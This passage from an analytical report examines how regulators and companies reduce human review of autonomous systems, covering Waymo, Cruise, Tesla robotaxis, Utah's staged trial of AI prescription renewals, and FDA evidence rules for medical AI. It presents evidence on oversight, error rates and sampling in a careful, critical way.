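This imbalance makes sense. One car in a flood is enough reason to avoid flooded roads, and if the restriction proves unnecessary, Waymo loses some trips. Allowing the cars back needs more evidence, because a mistake could injure someone. It also matters who judges that evidence. In the spring, Waymo restricted its own freeway driving and decided when to resume. Since the November ban, the DMV makes that decision in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action to the department. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company must show its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo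 can gather this evidence in its continuing freeway tests, which have specialists behind the wheel ready to brake.

### The suspension of Cruise

California took much broader action against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic to reduce risk.

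On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service. It considered the cars unsafe and concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo lost access to freeways but kept its city streets. Severity explains part of this, since no one was injured in Waymo's case, while the other case left a woman badly hurt. Trust in the company's data also matters. To remove only the unsafe part of a domain, a regulator must know which part that is, and it usually learns this from the operator. If it thinks the operator has withheld evidence, suspending the whole service is the safer choice.

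### Tesla without safety monitors

An operator can also give its software more authority without expanding its service area. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene. In January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no monitor aboard, which removed a reviewer who could stop a mistake before it caused a crash.

The monitored rides alone cannot justify removing the monitor. In the terms used earlier, they measure q(1 − s), the rate of mistakes that neither the car nor the monitor prevented. Without the monitor, the rate is q. If monitors had stopped nine out of ten dangerous mistakes, removing them would multiply the crash rate by ten, and no one could have predicted that increase from the earlier crash record. The same problem affects the crash figures Tesla publishes for its driver-assistance system, because a human driver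 supervises it.

Public evidence about the unmonitored rides is thin. Tesla was not publishing its driverless mileage when the IIHS released its analysis in July 2026, so outsiders could not calculate a comparable crash rate. In the crash reports it filed with NHTSA in 2025, Tesla also withheld, as confidential, the kind of descriptions that the IIHS researchers used to judge each incident. Tesla may have good internal evidence for removing the monitors. To let others check it, Tesla would have to publish how often monitors intervened, what would probably have happened if they had not, and how many miles its cars have driven and how many crashes they have had since the monitors left.

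## Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah and Doctronic, a health-technology company, wrote down in advance how doctors would reduce their review of an AI system that renews prescriptions for medicines patients already take. Tesla, by contrast, began offering rides without safety monitors before publishing how often the monitors intervened. When the Utah system went live in January 2026, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

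Utah law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but the state's "regulatory sandbox" allows officials to set a rule aside for a limited time while a company tests a product. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Utah's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company followed its own safety plan.

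### What the system may renew

The signed drug list has 192 entries, but the state has since removed two. The list covers common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
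2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The system asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system approves it. If the case is complex, contradictory or worrying, the system escalates it to a doctor.

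A patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. According to Medical Economics (2026), the patient pays $4, and anyone whose request the system doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. The last column applies the rule of three to a phase in which doctors find no serious errors.

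| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor | Serious-error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Up to 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Up to 0.3% |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month | Depends on the sample |

On the ladder of authority, these are action after approval, action reviewed afterwards and action checked by sampling.

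Published accounts of the trial differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the system would act alone in that class. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also gives 250 per class, but says random sampling of about 10% would follow directly. The agreement required only 250 patients in all, but it included a phase between approval and sampling in which every decision was reviewed retrospectively.

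The state later changed the first number. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, and only after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved. The figure "250 per class" is therefore roughly right now, but it is still wrong to say that the trial jumps straight to sampling.

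Requiring 250 patients in each drug class, rather than 250 in total, gives much stronger evidence about each class. The original drug list has nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly would have meant about 28 per class. With no serious errors in 28 cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate in that class would be about 10%. With none in 250 cases, the limit would be about 1.2%. For 95% confidence in all nine classes at once, it would be about 2.1% per class.

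The amendment covers only the move from phase one to phase two. If the 1,000 cases in phase two are still a total for all medicines, each class would get about 111, fewer than in phase one. The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who takes three blood-pressure medicines may count three times, even though a single oversight about their kidneys could make all three renewals wrong.

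The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no minimum scores. In the IDx-DR trial, the researchers set the minimum sensitivity and specificity before they enrolled anyone. Without a preset minimum, the office will already know the result when it decides whether 91% agreement is good enough.

### A different task before launch

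To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study found no invented clinical facts. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

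The two agreement rates suggest that the treatment measure was lenient. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four. Different diagnoses can reasonably lead to the same plan, since two viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids. But this makes 99.2% agreement on treatment weak evidence of how well the AI assessed each patient's condition.

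Renewing a prescription also differs from treating an urgent-care patient, who arrives with a new complaint and describes it. Someone renewing a heart medicine may feel fine, and whether to renew it can depend on a kidney test or a hospital stay since the last prescription. The study can show that the AI holds a competent medical conversation, but not how often it would miss a reason to stop a medicine.

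### What doctors agreed with in phase one

In phase one, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, and with 97% after a second review. They agreed with only 69% of its escalations. These rates measure different things from the urgent-care study.

| Agreement rate | Question | Likely cost of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | Would a clinician treat this new complaint in the same way? | Different treatment |
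| 91%, then 97% | Should this patient get the renewal? | An unsuitable medicine |
| 69% | Did this request need a doctor? | Delay and extra work |

The low figure for escalations is therefore the least worrying. It means doctors thought the system could have handled nearly a third of the cases it handed over. In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* described the system as generally overcautious and called this good. But an overcautious system saves less work, and because each escalation uses a doctor's time, Doctronic has a reason to make it escalate less, even though the office's published answers state that a company gains nothing under these agreements by doing so. If the company loosened the escalation rules, the system would start approving harder cases, and the earlier agreement rate would no longer describe its performance.

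The rise from 91% to 97% should also be interpreted cautiously. It means the second review settled about two-thirds of the disagreements in the system's favour. If the second reviewers looked only at disagreements, they could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because nobody rechecked the cases in which the first doctor had wrongly agreed with the system. A fairer check would give second reviewers a random mix of agreements and disagreements without telling them which were which.

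### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal-medicine doctors, has objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe. There are good reasons to think the objection is right.

Most renewals are probably appropriate, so a high rate of agreement with doctors wouldn't show that the system catches dangerous requests. If 95 of every 100 requests were safe to renew, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and miss every dangerous request. Similarly, a sepsis model that never gave an alert would have been right about 93% of stays in Michigan. Utah needs to know what share of unsafe requests the system catches. To measure that in a reasonable time, the state could add test cases with known problems, such as a patient who mentions black stools while asking for a blood thinner.

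Doctors and the system can also make the same mistake. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a recent blood test shows failing kidneys. If neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can see the test, both may approve the renewal, and the case counts as agreement. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also go along with it, as the radiologists often did when given false suggestions about mammograms. Having the doctor decide before seeing the recommendation would remove that influence, but the doctor still wouldn't see the blood test.

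The state's slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a better comparison than a percentage alone. If two doctors agree on 91% of requests, it makes no sense to demand 99% agreement from software. But the AI's disagreements can be more harmful even if they are no more frequent. Two doctors might disagree in nine cases out of 100 about whether to give 30 or 90 days' supply, while the AI's nine disagreements might include renewing a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding.

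About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the company had used a published scale to rate the severity of its disagreements with doctors, and that the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring, but the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms it learns of. It might not learn of a patient who faints from an unsuitable blood-pressure drug and goes to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot.

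### How many reviewed renewals are enough?

If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or 12 in the next 1,000. That might be acceptable for phase two if doctors review each renewal within hours, since they could often reach the patient before any harm. It would be less acceptable if they took a month. The state requires review "soon after" the prescription is issued, but its description of the phase gives no deadline.

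Phase three needs stronger evidence because doctors would never see most renewals. Even if the 1,250 cases in the first two phases produced no serious errors, the results would still be consistent with a serious-error rate of up to 0.24%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Sampling would make up the shortfall slowly. If doctors read 5% of renewals, they would see about one in 20 serious errors. At 1,000 renewals a month and a serious-error rate of 0.3%, they would find the first after about seven months on average.

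All of these figures assume that doctors find no serious errors, but they may have found some. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter, cites data that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals they reviewed, clinicians flagged 13 for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of that group.

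The rule of three still applies only if none of the 13 was serious. A single serious error in 250 cases would raise the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%. The state should therefore define a serious error before reviewers start counting, because anyone who defines it afterwards can choose a definition that makes the system pass or fail.

The reviewed cases also have to resemble the later ones. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 entries, ranging from fish-oil capsules and cholesterol-lowering statins to drugs for heart failure. It could reach 250 reviewed renewals with mostly statins. If only ten of those renewals were for a particular heart-failure drug, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26% even if all ten were correct. The state could require a minimum number of cases for each higher-risk medicine, or keep such medicines in phase one longer.

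Results from early patients may not hold for later ones, because early users may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology. A patient on ten medicines also gives the system more chances to miss an interaction. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged an unknown self-selection bias among users. The office had planned to look at basic safety before collecting results for specific patient populations, but differences between those groups are also a safety question.

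In its safety plan, Doctronic also promises to keep improving the AI by training it on clinical outcomes, so 250 cases from March are weaker evidence about the version running in September than about the March version.

### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

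The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data.

This was a good reason not to stop phase one, when the pilot could gather evidence at little risk. It didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get renewals before any doctor had reviewed them. The board also had a point about who oversaw the program. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the overseers were five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

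### Missing medical records

Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no public evidence that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. They concluded that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

The office largely accepts the premise in its memo of 6 May. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient received, but a full medical record may also contain kidney tests, a new pregnancy or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The office considered three options: requiring access to the record or a video visit, encouraging patients to accept one of them, or changing nothing. It chose encouragement, and patients who decline give a reason.

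The memo's main argument is that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests in batches. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking a doctor. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people with the most to gain. The memo also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

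These are fair comparisons, and they show that the alternative to an AI renewal is often no renewal. But the memo concedes that past records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. An emergency doctor can at least examine the patient. After three months, the state also had no robust evidence of benefit, and the agreement doesn't require a comparison group that could show whether the service helps people keep taking their medicines.

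The memo is inconsistent about which drugs are safe to renew without records. It says the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes blood tests for people taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. For the first three, it also proposes asking about bleeding before each refill, with a doctor reviewing any "yes". These extra conditions are sensible, but they suggest that the original list was too broad for a system with so little information. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, was on that list until the state removed it.

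### Who checks the results

Doctronic's own doctors review the renewals in phase one. They have the training to do this, but their employer wants the system to pass. In slides for the board, the state announced an independent evaluation and outside validation of the company's data. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state was still only reviewing the company's figures in November, with help from ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Even so, clinicians from outside the company are a clear improvement over Doctronic's own doctors, especially if they choose which cases to examine.

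An outside team also tested whether people could trick the system and found possible weaknesses. Agreement rates would not reveal these weaknesses, since most patients never try to deceive the system. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### The newer pilots

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks most of the medicines in Doctronic's pilot are low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that agreeing to one use of AI in health care can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

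Utah has already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines with an AI system. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and requires the system to hand the case to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Doctors review the system's first 250 requests.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions. Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and treat it with topical medicines, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. Stevens (2026) describes the therapy as postpartum care in *Utah launches health care AI push with new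 clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

Letting a system diagnose acne is a bigger step than letting it renew prescriptions, even though a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. The system makes the first decision about the patient's condition, whereas a renewal starts from a doctor's earlier decision. Doctronic's renewal results therefore provide almost no evidence about systems that diagnose acne, just as its urgent-care study provided little about renewals.

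The rules have become stricter in some respects. According to the office's published answers, a system ordinarily has to match the decisions of the clinicians checking it at a set rate before review can decrease, and it can't advance if it falls short. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. The numerical threshold fills an obvious gap in Doctronic's original agreement, although it still measures how often the system matches clinicians.

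### Whether phase two has begun

Public sources do not show whether any of Doctronic's drug groups has entered phase two. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, when Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The first 12-month term ended in October, and the pilot needed a new state decision to continue. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as operating under a state agreement.

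Few groups are likely to have qualified by the end of September. If only renewals that the AI completed count, there were fewer than 600 by then, so at most two groups could have reached 250. At that pace, all nine would need nearly three years. Blood thinners and related drugs have only five entries on the original list, so they could be among the last to qualify, and some of the riskiest medicines would then stay under review the longest.

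A draft law that Utah published on 24 November would treat the later phases as a distinct kind of authority. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. Phases two and three would not qualify, because checking a sample or checking after the patient has received the output would not count. Review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information would not count either, so even a phase-one approval could fail to qualify if the doctor lacked a crucial blood test.

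The draft would let systems act without meaningful review only under a temporary state agreement like Doctronic's, with regular audits and no waiver of malpractice liability. The legislature will consider the draft in 2027, and the office has asked for comments on the wording.

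## What the US regulator asks for before and after a medical AI is released

The FDA decides what evidence a manufacturer needs to sell a medical device in the United States, based largely on what the manufacturer says the device is for. If a company says its mole tool measures moles for dermatologists, the FDA can ask whether the measurements are accurate. If the company instead says the tool can tell people they do not have melanoma, the FDA can ask how often it is wrong, and in which people. Companies need the strongest evidence, such as IDx-DR's trial in ordinary clinics, to claim that a device can act without a doctor.

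### What the usual routes require

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If no equivalent exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, where it must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest route.

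*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people. The FDA can ask for such a test, but a company can often get clearance by testing its software on stored scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, of which 877 came through the 510(k) route and 22 through De Novo.

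| What the public record shows | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study of performance | 505 | 56% |
| A prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 5% |
| A randomised study | 12 | 1% |
| Information on subgroups by sex | 145 | 16% |
| Information on subgroups by age | 117 | 13% |
| A statement that there was no clinical study | 218 | 24% |

Only 53 devices, or 6%, had a study clearly described as prospective. The true number may be higher, because 259 of the 505 records that mentioned a study did not give its design. If those 259 studies had the same mix of designs as the others, about 12% of all devices would have prospective evidence.

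More recent counts are no more encouraging. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that summaries for 43.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave the sex of the people in the test data, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. Even a summary that gives these numbers may not report how well the device worked in each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that 77 of 545 published studies of radiology products reported both demographic data and performance by group. The title of another paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests that evidence of patients ending up healthier is even rarer.

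That paper also warns that gaps in evidence can carry over from one device to the next when each is cleared by comparison with the one before. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cancers in a prospective trial, and each successor passes if its detection rate on stored scans is at most three percentage points below its predecessor's. The third successor could find only 81% of cancers, even though each one passed.

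Recall figures are weak evidence that a clinical study prevents problems with a device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those whose records said there was none. But devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, so the type of device may explain part of the gap. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. A better reason to ask for a study is that, without one, a hospital doesn't know the device's error rate in patients like its own.

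### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA clears a particular version of a device, and a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages developers from improving software that they could retrain every few months. To avoid this problem, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, stating what it may change, how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that pass without a new submission. Changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests still need one.

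Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in February 2020, was an early device with a plan for future changes. It helps people without ultrasound training take pictures of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and how good the picture is. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, nurses new to ultrasound took the pictures and cardiologists judged them. The federal rule for this type of device requires a written protocol for future changes. The protocol must include the limit beyond which a change might significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the measures, methods and pass marks for testing changes within that limit.

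With invented numbers, retraining software like this under a plan could go as follows:

1. Permitted change: the company may retrain the software on more adult heart scans. It may not extend it to children or to other organs.
2. Test: nurses use the new version on 300 patients who played no part in the training, and cardiologists judge the pictures without knowing which version produced them.
3. Pass marks: the company must be 95% confident that the pictures are usable in at least 90% of all patients, and in at least 80% of patients with obesity, whose hearts are harder to image.
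4. Result: the pictures are usable in 282 of the 300 patients, or 94%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 91%. Among the 60 patients with obesity they are usable in 51, or 85%, but that interval starts at about 74%.
5. Decision: the new version passes overall and fails for patients with obesity, so the company can't release it under the plan.

The company might object that 85% is above 80%. It could test more patients with obesity, but only if it had described in the plan how it would do so. Otherwise it could keep adding patients until it passed by chance.

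Few devices have such plans so far. Of the 168 authorised in 2024, 28 had one, and more than half of those were in radiology. The plans cover only changes that the manufacturer makes. In Aberdeen, an upgrade to the X-ray machines changed the breast-screening AI's recall rate, although the AI itself stayed the same. A plan with a test and pass mark agreed in advance could have let the developer reset the threshold quickly, but somebody would still have had to notice that the images had changed.

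### Advice that a doctor can check

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its rules for software that advises doctors. Congress had decided in 2016 that some of this software is not a medical device, so its maker needs no clearance. The exemption has several conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a tool that reads mammograms is still a device however closely a radiologist checks it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes another condition, that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

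FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets these conditions. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the other conditions are met. This exemption does not cover software meant for patients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now be sold without FDA review.

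The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A day later, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

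Exempting advisory software from the regulator's review makes sense if doctors check its advice. But the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors check. A busy doctor may not, or may accept a wrong suggestion, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often did. A hospital that buys exempt software may be the first institution to test it on anyone, so it has good reason to run a silent trial.

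### Examining software as if it were a doctor

Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, fits these routes poorly. It can answer the same question in different ways, and its developer cannot list everything a patient might ask. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which uses generative AI.

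On 18 August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might assess these devices. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of what evidence it will expect. It asked for comments by 19 October.

The paper first grades risk on two scales: how much the software does by itself, from supplying information to acting autonomously, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale is close to the ladder of authority. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

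The next step is a test of competence, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) traces to the way doctors earn a licence, practise under supervision and are periodically re-evaluated. The manufacturer would begin with benchmarking, a set of tests without patients. These could cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and performance in different patient groups, according to *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026). "Clinical confirmation" would then check that the device works with real patients, clinicians and workflows, though not always through a prospective trial.

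A medical AI's test score may not predict its accuracy in a clinic whose records differ from those in the test. Suppose an AI system gives the right advice 98% of the time when a patient's record is complete and 80% of the time when it is not. In the test, 5% of the records are incomplete, and the system scores 97%. In a clinic for people who often change doctors, 40% are incomplete, and the system is right only 91% of the time. The test score was accurate for the records in the test, but the error rate in the clinic is three times as high. The clinic could have predicted this from its own files if the testers had published separate scores for complete and incomplete records. A test with only complete records would not have allowed this prediction, because it would not have measured the system's accuracy on incomplete ones.

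Examinations can therefore predict performance in a new setting to the extent that they include cases from that setting and report those results separately. They are less reliable for problems that nobody thought to include, such as the poor lighting and slow internet connections in the Thai eye clinics.

The comparison with doctors is also less reassuring than it sounds. A medical examination is useful partly because people who pass it tend to have other abilities it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. Software may pass without those abilities. Doctors also spend years under supervision after their written examinations, so much of the evidence for a device would have to come from clinical confirmation. That step would be the easier one to weaken, because a trial costs more than a benchmark. A doctor's competence also rarely changes overnight, but if a company builds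 its device on another firm's language model, an update to that model may alter the device after the FDA has examined it.

### Patients before proof

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the discussion paper also considers accepting more uncertainty before release in return for monitoring afterwards. A pilot called TEMPO already does this for some devices. Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the research rules on informed consent and ethics boards. The device must treat or manage one of a few chronic conditions, alongside clinician-supervised care, and must not pose a potential serious risk. The waiver applies only within a Medicare payment programme called ACCESS.

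In return, the manufacturer collects data on how patients fare and eventually applies for authorisation in the normal way. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects to admit about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

The FDA named Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices in July 2026, and three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Two of the four products use generative AI. Cadence Solutions' software helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure medicines, and Limbic is developing a voice agent that delivers talking therapy to people with significant depression or anxiety. Some of the first generative devices the agency oversees may therefore reach patients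 before any has been through its ordinary review. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

The pilot could produce evidence from the patients who will actually use the devices, which stored records cannot provide. Its weakness is that the published rules do not require a comparison group. People often join a blood-pressure programme after an unusually high reading, and their next reading tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. Depression also often improves with time. A company could therefore meet a goal set in advance even if its product helped no one, and detecting this would require a comparison with similar patients who did not use the product.

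Monitoring after release also needs a way to notice failures. Ren and colleagues searched American reports of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Software that misses slightly more cancers than it used to doesn't visibly break, so there may be no incident to report. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to change its reporting system to capture differences between training data and real patients (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

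European law makes every manufacturer more responsible for monitoring than US law does. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires companies to keep collecting data on their devices after sale. They must update their safety reports at least yearly for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones, and issue safety notices when they take corrective action. The EU AI Act also requires a monitoring plan covering the whole working life of any high-risk system, a category that includes many medical AI devices. This requirement was originally due to reach medical devices in August 2027, but EU lawmakers have backed a delay to August 2028.

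### Should a doctor have to review every decision?

While the FDA was asking how to test autonomous software, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that making doctors supervise it could harm patients. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote the August 2026 opinion article with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They predict in the opening, which appears on the Khosla Ventures page *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that AI alone will probably be better at "cognitive" medical work, such as diagnosis, than doctors working with or without it.

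The best evidence in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) concerns teams of people and AI. The article summarises a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results where people did better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse where the AI did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The article attributes this to experts' tendency to override good advice and to the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI.

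The expression q(1 − s) for errors that survive review left out this possibility, because it assumed that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. If reviewers catch a share s of the system's errors but wrongly overturn a share f of its correct decisions, the error rate after review is

q(1 − s) + f(1 − q)

Suppose doctors catch 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, their review raises the error rate to about 5.9%. At a new hospital where the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the same review lowers the error rate to about 11.6%. A wrongly overturned decision may also do less harm than a missed error, for example if it leads only to another test.

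Compulsory review also takes up doctors' time, as it did with the scans tagged normal in Germany's breast-screening study.

The argument's weak point is its evidence that AI already outperforms doctors in ordinary care. In one study the authors cite, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for doctors on 302 of those cases. In another, Microsoft's system was right about four times as often as doctors who were denied the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they normally have. In a trial with real patients, a voice assistant got people with diabetes to their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. That is an impressive result, but for a single, well-defined task. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a stake in the answer.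 Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that improving a measurable step in care may not make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial tested AI helping clinicians, so it can't show how AI would do alone, but it does show why a lead in simulated diagnosis is not enough to establish that patients will benefit.

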